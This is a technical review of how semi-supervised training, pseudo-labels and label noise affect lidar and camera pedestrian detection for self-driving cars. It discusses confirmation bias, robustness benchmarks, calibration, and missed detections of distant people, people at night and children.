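A student model can become more accurate than the teacher model that labels its training data. If the teacher misses one pedestrian in ten at random, the student trains on nine labeled pedestrians for every similar unlabeled one, and learns to detect all ten.

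Accuracy depends heavily on the confidence threshold, which developers often set by hand. Kong and Kim instead train a small network to choose it from the object's class and distance. When they left out the class, the pedestrian score was about eight points lower. *GeoTeacher* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds two techniques to existing teacher-student methods. The first trains the student to reproduce the relationships between the teacher's internal descriptions of a box's centre, edges and corners. The second deletes laser points from parts of objects so that the objects look partly hidden.

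The table gives average precision for lidar detectors. The Waymo figures are for the harder of the dataset's two difficulty levels, which includes objects with very few laser points.

| Training data | Source | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 1% of scenes labelled | Kong and Kim | 74.0 | 19.0 | 37.0 |
| The same, with unlabelled scenes added | Kong and Kim | 81.4 | 52.2 | 61.5 |
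| Waymo, 1% of recordings labelled | Kong and Kim | 42.4 | 34.7 | 5.6 |
| The same, with unlabelled recordings added | Kong and Kim | 51.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Waymo, about 80 recordings labelled | Li and colleagues | 57.4 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| The same, with 399 unlabelled recordings added | Li and colleagues | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| Waymo, all 798 training recordings labelled | Li and colleagues | 65.4 | 61.8 | 60.0 |

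Li and colleagues' detector averages 61.1 over the three classes when a tenth of Waymo's training recordings are labelled, compared with 62.4 for full supervision. With about 20 labelled recordings it averages 55.5, so gaining the last few points still requires many labels.

The comparison also makes the new method look better than it should, because the fully supervised detector was apparently trained without deleting laser points. On ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset, that technique alone raised the average from 53.3 to 55.5 without any unlabelled frames. With half of Waymo's recordings labelled, the method scored 66.4, four points above full supervision. Having fewer labels for the same recordings can't be an advantage, so the higher score must come from the training procedure, much of which a developer with all the labels could also use.

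### Results by class and distance

Kong and Kim's method raised the average score over Waymo's three classes from 27.6 to 36.7, but the pedestrian score fell by nine points. A related pedestrian score that also measures whether the detector gets each person's facing direction right fell from 27.7 to 13.8. Guessing directions at random would give about half the score that ignores direction, so the detector's estimates of direction were little better than random. Planning software needs this information to predict whether someone is about to step into the road.

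The size of the fall is uncertain because Kong and Kim used only one selection of labelled recordings for Waymo, with about 1,400 frames. On KITTI they averaged over three selections, and the pedestrian score rose steeply. But they describe the problem with pedestrians as well known. HSSDA, an earlier method that they compare with their own, scored 36.6 for pedestrians with the same type of detector. Its published software has a rule that drops the less certain pseudo-labels for pedestrians only. A developer can fix a problem like this, but needs reference labels for the affected class to notice it.

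Detection accuracy also falls with distance. ONCE contains a million lidar frames, of which people labelled 5,000 for training. With those labels alone, a detector scored 29.3 for pedestrians within 30 metres and 18.1 for those beyond 50 metres. In Li and colleagues' best result, which also uses the unlabelled frames, the score rose to 61.2 within 30 metres but only to 25.1 beyond 50 metres.

When the unlabelled data for PTPM, one of the methods they built on, grew from 100,000 frames to a million, its pedestrian score rose from 52.0 to 55.0 within 30 metres but fell from 20.9 to 20.3 beyond 50 metres. This is probably because distant people reflect few laser points, so the teacher model's detections of them have low confidence scores and the software discards them.

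Changes that raise a method's average score can make it worse at detecting distant pedestrians. When Li and colleagues added their techniques to another method, ProficientTeacher, the average score across all classes rose from 61.4 to 63.2, but the score for pedestrians beyond 50 metres fell from 26.0 to 22.7. A car at 80 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres in just over two seconds. The pedestrian score fell by a similar amount with 100,000 and with 500,000 unlabelled frames, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

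Neither paper reports separate scores for partly hidden pedestrians. Li and colleagues do say that pseudo-labels tend to be biased towards objects with regular, complete shapes and to miss hidden ones, which is why they delete laser points.

### Confirmation bias

A student model tends not to pick up its teacher's random mistakes, but it does learn the consistent ones. The teacher is then updated towards the student, so the next round of pseudo-labels repeats those mistakes with higher confidence, a problem researchers call confirmation bias.

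To explain their pedestrian results, Kong and Kim examined the predictions that their detector made with a confidence above 0.8. Of 1,180 predicted pedestrians, 671 (57 per cent) were wrong, compared with 12 per cent of predicted cars. Many of the false pedestrians were poles and signs, which look much like a standing person in a lidar scan. Raising the confidence threshold does not help much when most of the confident pedestrian detections are wrong.

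The process that produces those false alarms can also teach a detector to overlook people. Suppose that 1 per cent of the pedestrians in the invented developer's recordings wear dark clothing at night. The hand-labelled frames contain 500 boxes around such people, and the million unlabelled frames contain about 50,000 more appearances. If the teacher detects only 10 per cent of these, it labels about 5,000 and leaves about 45,000 unmarked, which the training procedure treats as background.

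If the student sees every frame equally often, it gets 5,500 examples that label a dark figure at night as a pedestrian and 45,000 that label such a figure as part of the road. Only 11 per cent of its examples of these pedestrians are labelled correctly, compared with all of them before the developer added the unlabelled frames. The student learns to give such figures a confidence of about 11 per cent, far below any normal threshold. As the teacher becomes more like the student, it labels fewer of them as pedestrians in the next round.

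According to Kong and Kim, several methods protect pedestrians by keeping a fixed ratio between labelled and unlabelled data, for example one to one. At that ratio, half of the student's dark figures in the invented example would come from human labels, and 55 per cent of the examples would be right. With four unlabelled frames for each labelled one, the ratio Li and colleagues use, 28 per cent would be right. However, repeating the hand-labelled frames may lead the student to memorise the people in them, because if each person appears in 30 frames, the 500 boxes show only about 17 people.

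This calculation assumes that dark figures have nothing in common with other pedestrians. A real network also learns from people in bright clothes and in daylight, and it may recognise the same shape in the dark. This is how student networks sometimes detect people that their teacher networks miss. Nobody can predict how much this will help with a particular group, so the developer needs reference labels for that group to measure the effect.

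### Pre-training and foundation models

Self-supervised pre-training avoids pseudo-labels at first. One common form trains the network to fill in hidden parts of an image. Sathyam and Li describe another, contrastive learning, in which the network receives two altered versions of one image and learns to give them similar internal descriptions, while giving other images different ones. No teacher model mislabels a dark figure as road, but the network may still learn little about that person, because she takes up few pixels and differs little from her surroundings. The network can reconstruct the frame quite well without her.

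Developers can also transfer what an image foundation model has learned to a lidar network. Camera and lidar record the same street, so software can match each laser point to a pixel. The lidar network then learns to reproduce the foundation model's internal description of that pixel, usually by minimising the squared distance between the two. Researchers typically test the network by training it further with labels for 1 or 10 per cent of the scans. The benefit should be largest with the fewest labels, since a network with plenty of labels can learn the same things from them. The lidar network could inherit the camera's weakness at night, as it could from labels made with camera images.

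A foundation model still needs labels in driving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlock the Power of Unlabeled Data in Language Driving Model*, took a large model trained on images and text and taught it to answer questions about road scenes, such as which objects matter to the driver. The model scored 44.9 out of 100 when trained with 5 per cent of the human answers and 60.7 with all of them. The part of the score that measures how many of the relevant objects the model names rose from 36.6 to 49.2.

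The developers then trained the model in two rounds on its own answers for the unlabelled images, which raised the total score to 54.3. Much of the gain came from wording, as one measure of word overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.17 to 0.67. The score for naming relevant objects rose to 40.1 after the first round but fell to 35.2 after the second, slightly lower than before the developers used any unlabelled images.

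Pre-training may be more useful against wrong labels than against missing ones. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) kept a network pre-trained without labels unchanged and trained only a simple final layer on noisy labels. This gave the best result at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs with real annotators' mistakes. Such a simple layer has little capacity to memorise individual errors. However, each photograph shows one object and every object has a label, so CIFAR-N does not test the effect of missing labels.

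### Automatic labelling with past and future frames

A car has to detect a pedestrian from the frames it has recorded so far, but software that labels the recordings afterwards can also use later frames and spend minutes on each one. It detects people in every frame and links the detections into tracks. If it detects a woman clearly at 20 metres, it can follow her track back to 60 metres and label her there, where no single frame would have been enough to detect her. This labels distant and half-hidden people, whom ordinary pseudo-labels tend to leave out.

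In a comparison that Kong and Kim published of methods trained with 1 per cent of Waymo's labels, A-Teacher, which refines its pseudo-labels with neighbouring frames, had the highest pedestrian score, at 40.8. The best single-frame method scored 36.6, and the same type of detector trained on the labels alone scored 27.3. For vehicles, A-Teacher scored 49.2, below the best single-frame method at 53.7. The extra frames may explain some of A-Teacher's advantage for pedestrians, but the methods also differ in other ways.

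Tracking can't recover a person whom the software never detects. If the software misses people in dark clothing at 10 metres as well as at 60, there is no track to extend. Tracking can also repeat a mistake. If the software mistakes a pole for a pedestrian in a few clear frames, tracking may label the pole as a pedestrian in all thirty.

Some developers label new datasets without human labelling. Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, mounted a wide-angle camera next to one with a zoom lens and ran an existing vehicle detector on both. They transferred the zoom camera's detections of distant vehicles to the wide-angle images and trained a new detector on 17,553 frames labelled this way. The existing detector had presumably learned from human labels in another dataset, so the method avoids labelling new recordings by hand but still depends on earlier human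 labels.

The new detector's average precision was 52.8 on test frames with automatic labels, but 30.2 on a subset that people had labelled by hand. The hand-labelled frames may have been harder than the rest, but a gap that large suggests that the detector had learned many of the automatic labeller's mistakes and that repeating them raised its score on the automatically labelled frames.

### Cheaper labels and better-chosen frames

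Weak supervision still uses human annotators but requires less work from them. *MixSup* (2024) replaces most 3D boxes with rough outlines that an annotator draws in three clicks. On 100 frames, the laser points inside these outlines overlapped with those in accurate labels by about 81 per cent (points in both divided by points in either). For the larger experiments, the researchers simulated the clicked outlines by distorting accurate boxes. One version moved each box by up to 10 centimetres and enlarged it by up to half.

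Clicks simulated this way cover every object that a careful annotator had already boxed, but a real annotator working quickly may miss a pedestrian entirely. The experiment therefore tests the effect of imprecise labels and provides little evidence about the effect of missing ones.

*Are Dense Labels Always Necessary for 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud?* (2024) presents *SS3D++*, a method that needs a label for only one object per scene. Most of the real objects have no label, so the training procedure can't treat everything else as background. It has to find the unlabelled objects using pseudo-labels, which again creates a risk of confirmation bias. The paper reports that, with this method, it hardly mattered whether the labelled object in each scene was easy, hard or chosen at random. It also reports that the method tolerated badly placed boxes better than full supervision did. These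 tests measured only car detection, and cars are larger and much more uniform than pedestrians.

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by selecting which frames to label. The developer trains a detector, sends annotators the unlabelled frames it is least sure about, and trains it again. This finds figures that the detector scores at about 50 per cent confidence, but, like a ranked search for label errors, it misses a person in dark clothing scored at 2 per cent. To help find such people, the invented developer could reserve part of each round for frames chosen at random from rainy nights. Researchers usually simulate active learning by revealing hidden labels in a finished dataset, so their experiments don't show how well it works when annotators misunderstand an instruction or skip a figure they can't make out.

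### Deliberately damaged labels

In the experiments so far, detectors trained with few human labels also learned from wrong automatic ones, so the effects of the two problems are mixed. Chadwick and Newman separated them by adding random errors to KITTI's training labels and leaving the test labels intact. Their camera detector scored 62.9 for cars with the original training labels. The score fell to 51.8 when they removed half of the boxes, to 50.2 when they shifted and resized half of them, and to 38.5 when they changed the class of every object in half of the images. It fell to 31.7 when they combined missing, misplaced and invented boxes.

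Invented boxes alone did less harm. The score was 56.0 with an extra box in a quarter of the images and 58.7 with one in half of them. Adding more false boxes is unlikely to have improved the score, so differences of two or three points between these results may be due to chance.

Lidar networks also tolerate some random label errors. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) notes that getting 2 or 5 per cent of labels wrong does little harm, while rates above 50 per cent prevent useful learning. It tests errors that replace a class with any other at random, and errors that favour similar classes, such as labelling a truck as a bus, which are closer to the mistakes human labellers make.

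The clearest comparison of random and systematic label errors comes from medicine. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained networks on deliberately damaged outlines of brain tumours in scans. Random distortions, even unrealistically large ones, reduced the overlap between the networks' outlines and the correct ones by only 4 to 6 per cent. Moving every training outline in the same direction reduced the overlap by about 10 per cent when the shift was five pixels, and by about 53 per cent for most networks, including one trained with a teacher and a student, when it was 30 pixels. Removing a random part of each labelled tumour, half of it on average, did no measurable harm, but always removing the left half reduced the overlap by 5 to 8 per cent.

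The experiment applied a new random distortion each time a network trained on a scan, so the errors averaged out over training. With real annotation errors, the network trains on the same wrong outline every time. The experiment therefore probably understates the harm from random errors. This problem doesn't affect its result for constant shifts, and driving labels contain similar shifts, such as the misplaced boxes around fast vehicles that Justo Miro and colleagues found.

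Chadwick and Newman tested only random removal of boxes. With half of the boxes removed, the detector still had labelled examples of every kind of car. If the missing half had been all the distant cars, the detector would have had no labelled examples of distant cars, and thousands of examples in which a distant car counted as background. Their result of 51.8 does not cover this case. A controlled comparison would remove the same number of boxes in two ways, at random and from a single group.

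### Why noise-robust training needs trusted labels

Some training methods are designed to ignore wrong labels. One type replaces the usual penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled answer. That penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. A robust alternative is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

In the invented example, 11 per cent of the dark figures have a pedestrian label. If the network gives each of them the same probability p of being a pedestrian, the average robust penalty is 0.11 × (1 − p) + 0.89 × p, or 0.11 + 0.78p. This is lowest when p is zero, whereas the ordinary penalty is lowest when p is 0.11. The robust method therefore treats the correct labels as noise and removes the small probability that a lower threshold might have picked up.

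Co-teaching has a similar weakness. It trains two networks, and each picks the examples with the lowest penalties to train the other. Chadwick and Newman applied it to individual objects instead of whole images, and the score recovered from 31.7 to 60.5 when combined random damage affected half of the labels. The method relies on wrong labels being a minority and forming no pattern. When most dark figures are labelled as background, the few labelled correctly have the highest penalties, and co-teaching discards them. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) warn in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that selecting by low penalty can also leave out correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn.

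Zhu and colleagues prove that the difficulty extends beyond these methods. For two classes, they define relative signal strength as (share of figures labelled pedestrian − ½) / (true chance that the figure is a pedestrian − ½), with negative values set to zero. If 95 per cent of a certain kind of figure really are pedestrians and 76 per cent are labelled as such, the strength is 0.26/0.45, or 0.58, and a network with enough examples will learn the right answer. If only 11 per cent are labelled as pedestrians, the strength is zero. When inputs with zero strength make up a share ε of all inputs, no method that has only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error rate below ε/2, however many examples it gets.

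They also prove that training as if the labels were correct is close to the best possible approach in the worst case. These results apply to a classifier that picks the more likely class. A car could use a lower threshold and brake for people it detects with 10 per cent confidence, but this would cause more false alarms. A lower threshold would not help if the teacher never labels such people.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that, with one noisy label per example, different combinations of true classes and annotator mistakes fit the labels equally well. In their example, labels split 25, 45 and 30 per cent between three classes. The true split could be 18, 59 and 23 per cent, or 13, 70 and 17, depending on which mistakes the annotators tend to make. Similarly, if a developer's labels mark few pedestrians at night, there may have been few pedestrians, or the labeller may have missed most of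 them. Any penalty calculated from the labels alone is the same in both cases.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that C classes require at least 2C − 1 labels per example, so pedestrian and background would need three. The labels must be separate draws, so three runs of one automatic labeller would not count. They generate the extra labels from similar examples to save work. This would not help with dark figures, because the examples most similar to them are other dark figures without labels.

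Trusted labels can reveal bias in the training labels. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) reports that networks quickly become overconfident when the training labels are biased. Its method estimates the bias by comparing predictions with clean labels in a validation set, then removes it. The hypothetical developer could similarly have people label a random sample of night frames. If they found that the teacher marks only one dark figure in ten, the developer would know to treat a confidence of 10 per cent for such figures as near certainty. This works only if the sample includes enough dark figures and the annotators can see them.

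### Labels that the label budget leaves out

The detectors described as using 1 per cent of the labels depended on many more. In KITTI, 1 per cent of the training set is 37 scenes, but Kong and Kim tested their design choices on a validation set of 3,769 labelled scenes, about a hundred times as many. One choice was how much overlap to require for a box to count as a good pseudo-label. Raising the requirement from 70 to 80 per cent increased the pedestrian score from 41.1 to 52.2. Raising it to 85 per cent barely changed the pedestrian score but lowered the cyclist score from 61.5 to 47.6. They chose 80 per cent as the most balanced setting.

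A developer with only 37 labelled scenes could hardly have made that choice reliably. Those scenes would contain only about 22 pedestrian labels if such labels are as common as in the KITTI images that Penquitt and colleagues audited. Kong and Kim kept the same setting for Waymo without retuning it, and the results for pedestrians there were poor.

Li and colleagues also compared settings on labelled validation data. ONCE has 5,000 labelled frames for training and 3,000 for validation, so the true label budget was 60% larger than the stated one. This seems to have inflated their results less, since the four confidence thresholds they tried gave averages between 54.8 and 55.5. Their Waymo experiment used about 20 labelled recordings for training and 202 labelled recordings for the final scores.

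A fairer experiment would count every label that influenced the detector. If the hypothetical developer sets aside 2,000 of its 10,000 hand-labelled frames to choose the detector's thresholds and version, it has 8,000 left for training.

Errors in the test labels also make rankings of methods less trustworthy. Justo Miro and colleagues tested VoxelNeXt, a lidar detector that had set a record on the Argoverse 2 driving dataset, after moving the validation boxes by random amounts typical of the errors they had measured in a few sequences. The detector's scores fell by more than the margin by which it had set the record. Chadwick and Newman's automatic test labels changed the order of two methods. Ordinary co-teaching scored slightly worse than no treatment on those labels (51.7 versus 52.8) but slightly better on the hand labels (32.1 versus 30.2). Both differences are small enough to be chance,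 but a developer with only the automatic test labels would have picked the detector that did worse on the hand-labelled frames.

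## Controlled experiments on robustness and on recognising unfamiliar scenes

In most of the accuracy experiments, the test recordings came from the same cities, sensors and weather as the training recordings. A detector trained with few labels could match one trained with all the labels on such a test and still do worse in fog or in another country. Checking this would require training the same network twice on the same recordings, once with few labels and once with all of them, and testing both versions in conditions like these. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. Researchers tend either to vary the number of labels and test in ordinary conditions, or to test in difficult conditions after training with all the labels.

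The two detectors should also be about equally accurate in ordinary conditions. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested segmentation networks on almost 400,000 images generated from Cityscapes and two general photo collections. In most cases, the networks that performed better were also more robust to image damage. A detector trained with few labels that does badly in fog may therefore just be less accurate in all conditions.

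Exactly equal accuracy is hard to arrange, so researchers often compare a model with the trend across other models. Suppose one fully labelled version of the invented detector finds 98 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 90 per cent in fog, and a weaker version finds 94 and 80 per cent. A straight line through these points predicts 85 per cent in fog for a detector that finds 96 per cent in clear weather. If a few-label detector finds 96 per cent in clear weather but only 78 per cent in fog, it has a weakness that the clear-weather test didn't show.

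Some evidence from photographs suggests that having fewer labels doesn't by itself cause such a weakness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) cites earlier work in which most models trained on random subsets of a dataset followed the same trend as the model trained on the full dataset. But in the paper's own experiments, both the quantity and quality of labels affected robustness. Training on random subsets also doesn't test the effect of systematic errors in pseudo-labels, which are generated automatically.

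### How researchers measure robustness

Most tests use software to damage recordings that people have already labelled. Robo3D, a lidar benchmark, applies eight kinds of damage to nuScenes and to SemanticKITTI, a dataset with a class for every laser point. Three of them simulate fog, snow and wet ground. Motion blur distorts the scan, and missing beams thin it out. The other three imitate interference from another lidar, incomplete echoes and a switch to a different sensor. RoboBEV, a related benchmark for multi-camera systems, includes failed cameras and lost frames.

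The usual score for lidar segmentation is the overlap between the network's output and the labels. It is the number of points in both divided by the number in either, averaged over classes. Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, use Robo3D's main measure, the mean corruption error. For each kind of damage, it adds up the network's errors at three severities and divides by a reference network's errors:

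corruption error = sum of (1 − score) / sum of (1 − reference score)

If a network scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in increasingly thick fog, and the reference network scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is 1.5/1.2, or 125 per cent. The final figure is the mean over all eight kinds of damage. Lower is better, and the reference network scores 100.

A network that scores higher in clear weather will usually have a lower corruption error, even if its score drops just as much in fog. Researchers therefore also report the resilience rate, the score on corrupted data divided by the score on clean data.

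Abou Haidar and colleagues retrained ten networks with the same settings, and all of them did substantially worse on damaged scans. On clean scans, FRNet had the best average score across SemanticKITTI's 19 classes, at 66.0. But when pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were merged into one class, FRNet scored 55.6 on it, while an older network called Minkowski scored 83.5. A robustness score averaged over classes can also hide poor accuracy on people, so the developer of a pedestrian detector needs the figures for people in each condition.

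### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

Adding artificial damage to images suits a developer with few labels because the existing labels stay valid. A pedestrian is in the same place after software adds fog to a frame, so one labelled frame can be used to test eight kinds of damage at three severities. Images taken in real bad weather need new labels, which are especially slow to make.

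Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on two sets of images. The first was Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, and the second was ACDC, a collection of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

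| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is a reliable substitute overall, though not for every condition. This is too generous for a safety claim, because one test accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other for fog and 7 per cent for night (the squared correlations). Developers particularly need to know how well perception works at night, when people in dark clothing are hardest to see.

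A network's performance in artificial frost predicts its performance in real fog better than its performance in artificial fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may affect networks similarly. It is also possible that the frost and real-fog tests both partly measure how good a network is in general, which would produce a decent correlation between almost any two tests.

A high correlation also shows only that the two tests rank networks similarly. If every network lost exactly twice as many points in real snow as in artificial snow, the correlation would be perfect, but a developer relying on the artificial test would underestimate the real loss by half. All the networks learned from Cityscapes' human labels, so the results don't show whether artificial damage predicts the failures of networks trained on pseudo-labels.

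A hypothetical developer can use artificially corrupted data to find weaknesses in its perception system and choose between versions. The developer needs data from real fog, with the pedestrians labelled, to measure how often the system misses pedestrians in those conditions.

### Pre-training and unlabelled data under stress

Puy, Gidaris and colleagues (2023) provide the cleanest comparison of a network with and without pre-training in *Three Pillars improving Vision Foundation Model Distillation for Lidar*. They trained a large lidar network on all the nuScenes labels, either from scratch or after pre-training it to reproduce an image foundation model's internal features. The pre-training used unlabelled scans from nuScenes alone or from four different lidars. The last two columns of the table give the networks' scores, without further training, on two datasets recorded with other sensors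 and scored on merged classes.

| Pre-training | nuScenes, clean | nuScenes, damaged | Resilience rate | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 63.5 | 80.6 | 28.6 | 54.0 |
| nuScenes | 77.9 | 65.2 | 83.7 | 29.6 | 57.1 |
| Four lidars | 78.4 | 65.7 | 83.8 | 36.6 | 59.1 |

Pre-training made almost no difference on clean scans but added about two points on damaged ones, so the gain in robustness doesn't come from better accuracy on clean scans. The gain is modest, and the experiment covers only one network and one set of labels.

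Pre-training also doesn't make up for missing labels. With 1 per cent of the nuScenes labels, pre-training on four lidars raised the clean score from 35.2 to 50.7. Even if the network scored just as well on damaged scans, it would still do worse than the fully labelled network without pre-training, which scores 63.5 on them. With 10 per cent of the labels, the pre-trained network had a clean score of 69.2. If it kept the same 84 per cent of that score on damaged scans, it would average about 58.

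Moving to another sensor did far more harm than artificial fog or snow. A few labels from the new sensor help more than pre-training does. When Puy and colleagues trained the network from scratch on 1 per cent of SemanticKITTI's labels, it scored 49.6, compared with 36.6 for the best network that had only nuScenes labels. This probably understates the benefit, because the first score covers the full list of classes and the second covers a shorter, merged list. A developer that changes its lidar supplier should therefore budget for new labels.

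Unlabelled recordings help most when they come from the conditions in which the detector will work. Adding scans from the other three lidars, including SemanticKITTI's, to the pre-training raised the score by seven points on SemanticKITTI and by two on SemanticPOSS, which contributed no scans. *Boosting Supervised Learning Performance with Co-training* (2021) reports a similar effect with cameras. Its detector learned to find objects from labels while also learning to reorder shuffled pieces of unlabelled images. In night tests, the detector averaged 42.9 without the puzzle, 43.3 with puzzles made from daytime images, and 45.2 when night images were added. The score for detecting people rose only from 47.6 to 48.5.

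The same paper contains a rare comparison at equal accuracy, in which self-supervision did not make detectors more robust to degraded images. Three detectors, one trained normally and two with an added self-supervised task, all scored about 77.6 on clear images. On the most heavily degraded images, the normally trained detector and the one that also judged how far an image had been rotated both scored 15.4, while the one that also solved puzzles scored 14.0.

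Results for photographs are more favourable. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that adding a self-supervised task barely changed ordinary accuracy but improved resistance to fog, snow, blur and wrong labels. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained without labels coped better with many kinds of shift than those trained with them. They argue that labels encourage a network to learn whatever predicts the label. A pedestrian detector might learn to rely on zebra crossings, while a network trained to describe the whole image would probably be less prone to this.

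Sathyam and Li argue in their survey that broad pre-training should help driving systems in rare situations and when sensors change, but they do not measure this. The method of pre-training matters. In Puy and colleagues' comparison, two older methods that used a network from the same family as the reference network had corruption errors of 105.6 and 106.1, worse than the reference's 100.

Other pre-training studies have most of what is needed to test the effect of fewer labels properly. *Beyond One Shot, Beyond One Perspective* (2025) measures corruption error on damaged nuScenes scans. *HilDA* (2026) trains with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100 per cent of the nuScenes labels and, in a separate experiment, tests on 2,076 lidar scans from real rain, snow and fog. Running the weather test at each label share, with and without pre-training, would show whether networks trained with few labels fall below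 the trend.

Unlabelled data can also make a model worse. *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) lists three causes: unlabelled examples from a different mix of situations, damaged inputs, and wrong pseudo-labels. Someone who can add altered recordings to a fleet's unlabelled data could cause such faults deliberately.

### Gaps between groups

An average gain from unlabelled data can leave some groups behind. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) shows, in theory and in classification experiments, that semi-supervised learning tends to help most where the model was already accurate, because it makes better pseudo-labels there. To measure this, the paper proposes a benefit ratio for each group, the share of the possible improvement that the unlabelled data delivers:

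(score with unlabelled data − score with few labels) / (score with all labels − score with few labels)

The driving results only partly fit this pattern. In Li and colleagues' Waymo experiment with about 80 labelled recordings, the ratio was 0.61 for vehicles, 0.85 for pedestrians and slightly above 1 for cyclists, so the classes with the lowest initial scores benefited most. All three ratios are somewhat too high, because the detector trained on fully labelled data lacked one of the training techniques. In Kong and Kim's experiment, cyclists also started lowest and gained most, but pedestrians got worse. The results by distance fit the theory better, since the unlabelled ONCE frames helped far more with nearby pedestrians than with distant ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a class is safe because it gained on average, and has to calculate the ratio separately for near and far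 objects, and for day and night.

The evidence on children comes from tests of existing detectors, not from experiments comparing many labels with few. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 top-performing detectors it examined missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors and found that their miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. When it compared times of day, the gap was 22 points by day and 25 at night.

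Children appear in recordings less often than adults, partly because they are at school for much of the day, and the 2019 study suggests that detectors learn mainly what adults look like. It also points out that children are smaller and move less predictably. With the KITTI camera, a child 1.1 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 20 metres, while an adult appears that high at 31 metres. More labelled examples of children would help with their rarity in the data but would not make them appear larger in the image. To separate the effects of rarity and size, a developer could compare how well a detector finds children and adults who appear equally tall in the image.

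Fewer labels would worsen the shortage of children in the training data. If 5 per cent of the pedestrians in the hypothetical developer's recordings are children, its 10,000 hand-labelled frames contain 2,500 boxes around children. If each child appears in 30 frames, those boxes show only about 83 different children. The million unlabelled frames contain about 8,300 children, but a teacher model that often misses children will leave many of them unlabelled.

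The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Bias Behind the Wheel* reports an average difference in miss rate of only 0.44 points between people with light and dark skin. The difference was 0.15 points by day and 3.16 at night. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested one detector with 1,000 images for each skin tone. The detector found more of the people with lighter skin, but a measure based on its confidence showed no significant difference. The share of people found matters more for safety than the confidence measure.

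### Calibration and overconfidence

A planner that brakes for likely pedestrians relies on the detector's confidence matching how often its detections are correct. To measure this match, called calibration, engineers group detections by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its detections that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector reports 6,000 pedestrians with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and 93 per cent of them are real. It reports another 4,000 with an average confidence of 70 per cent, and 60 per cent of those are real. The gaps are 2 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2 percentage points.

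Calibration is measured only on objects that the detector reports, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the pedestrians. The result also depends on the reference labels. The student that learned to give dark figures at night a confidence of about 11 per cent is perfectly calibrated when measured against the same kind of automatic labels. Human labels would identify all of these figures as people, and measured against them the student's confidence would be far too low.

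Confirmation bias is a good reason to suspect that semi-supervised training makes detectors overconfident. In *Collaborative Learning for Semi-Supervised LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, Yang and Condurache (2026) write that it can worsen networks' existing calibration errors. They train three networks that each read the lidar scan in a different form and supply labels to one another, so no network relies on a single teacher. They also add a small penalty for extreme confidence, in case the networks' confidence becomes unreliable when conditions change or labels are very scarce.

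Kong and Kim's results allow a rough check of their detector's calibration. Only 43 per cent of the pedestrians it reported with more than 80 per cent confidence were correct, so its confidence in them was at least 37 points too high, though badly placed boxes around real people may account for part of this. Its confidence about cars was compatible with good calibration. Without the same figures for a detector trained only on the labelled scenes, we cannot tell how much of the overconfidence came from the pseudo-labels.

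Yang and Condurache argue that confidence scores remain useful for comparing networks even when the scores are inaccurate, provided the networks had a reasonable amount of labelled data. A network that is consistently more confident than another on the same scans tends to give better answers. That is enough for choosing pseudo-labels, but using the scores in a planner requires knowing whether answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten.

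The developer can correct much of the error by using human-labelled frames kept out of training to adjust the confidence scores. It should make separate adjustments for day and night, and check the result in real fog, because an adjustment made in clear weather may not work there.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

Recalibration doesn't help much with objects that are missing from the detector's training data. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, note that image classifiers often assign high confidence to images unlike any they were trained on. They give a carnival and a cycling event as examples of scenes that could cause a car to make errors. Relying on low confidence alone as a warning will therefore miss some of the most dangerous cases.

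Low confidence can have two different causes. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review by engineers at Bosch Car Multimedia, separates uncertainty in the data, as when fog or a parked van hides part of a person, from uncertainty due to gaps in the training set. Having few labels mainly increases the second kind, which more labels would reduce.

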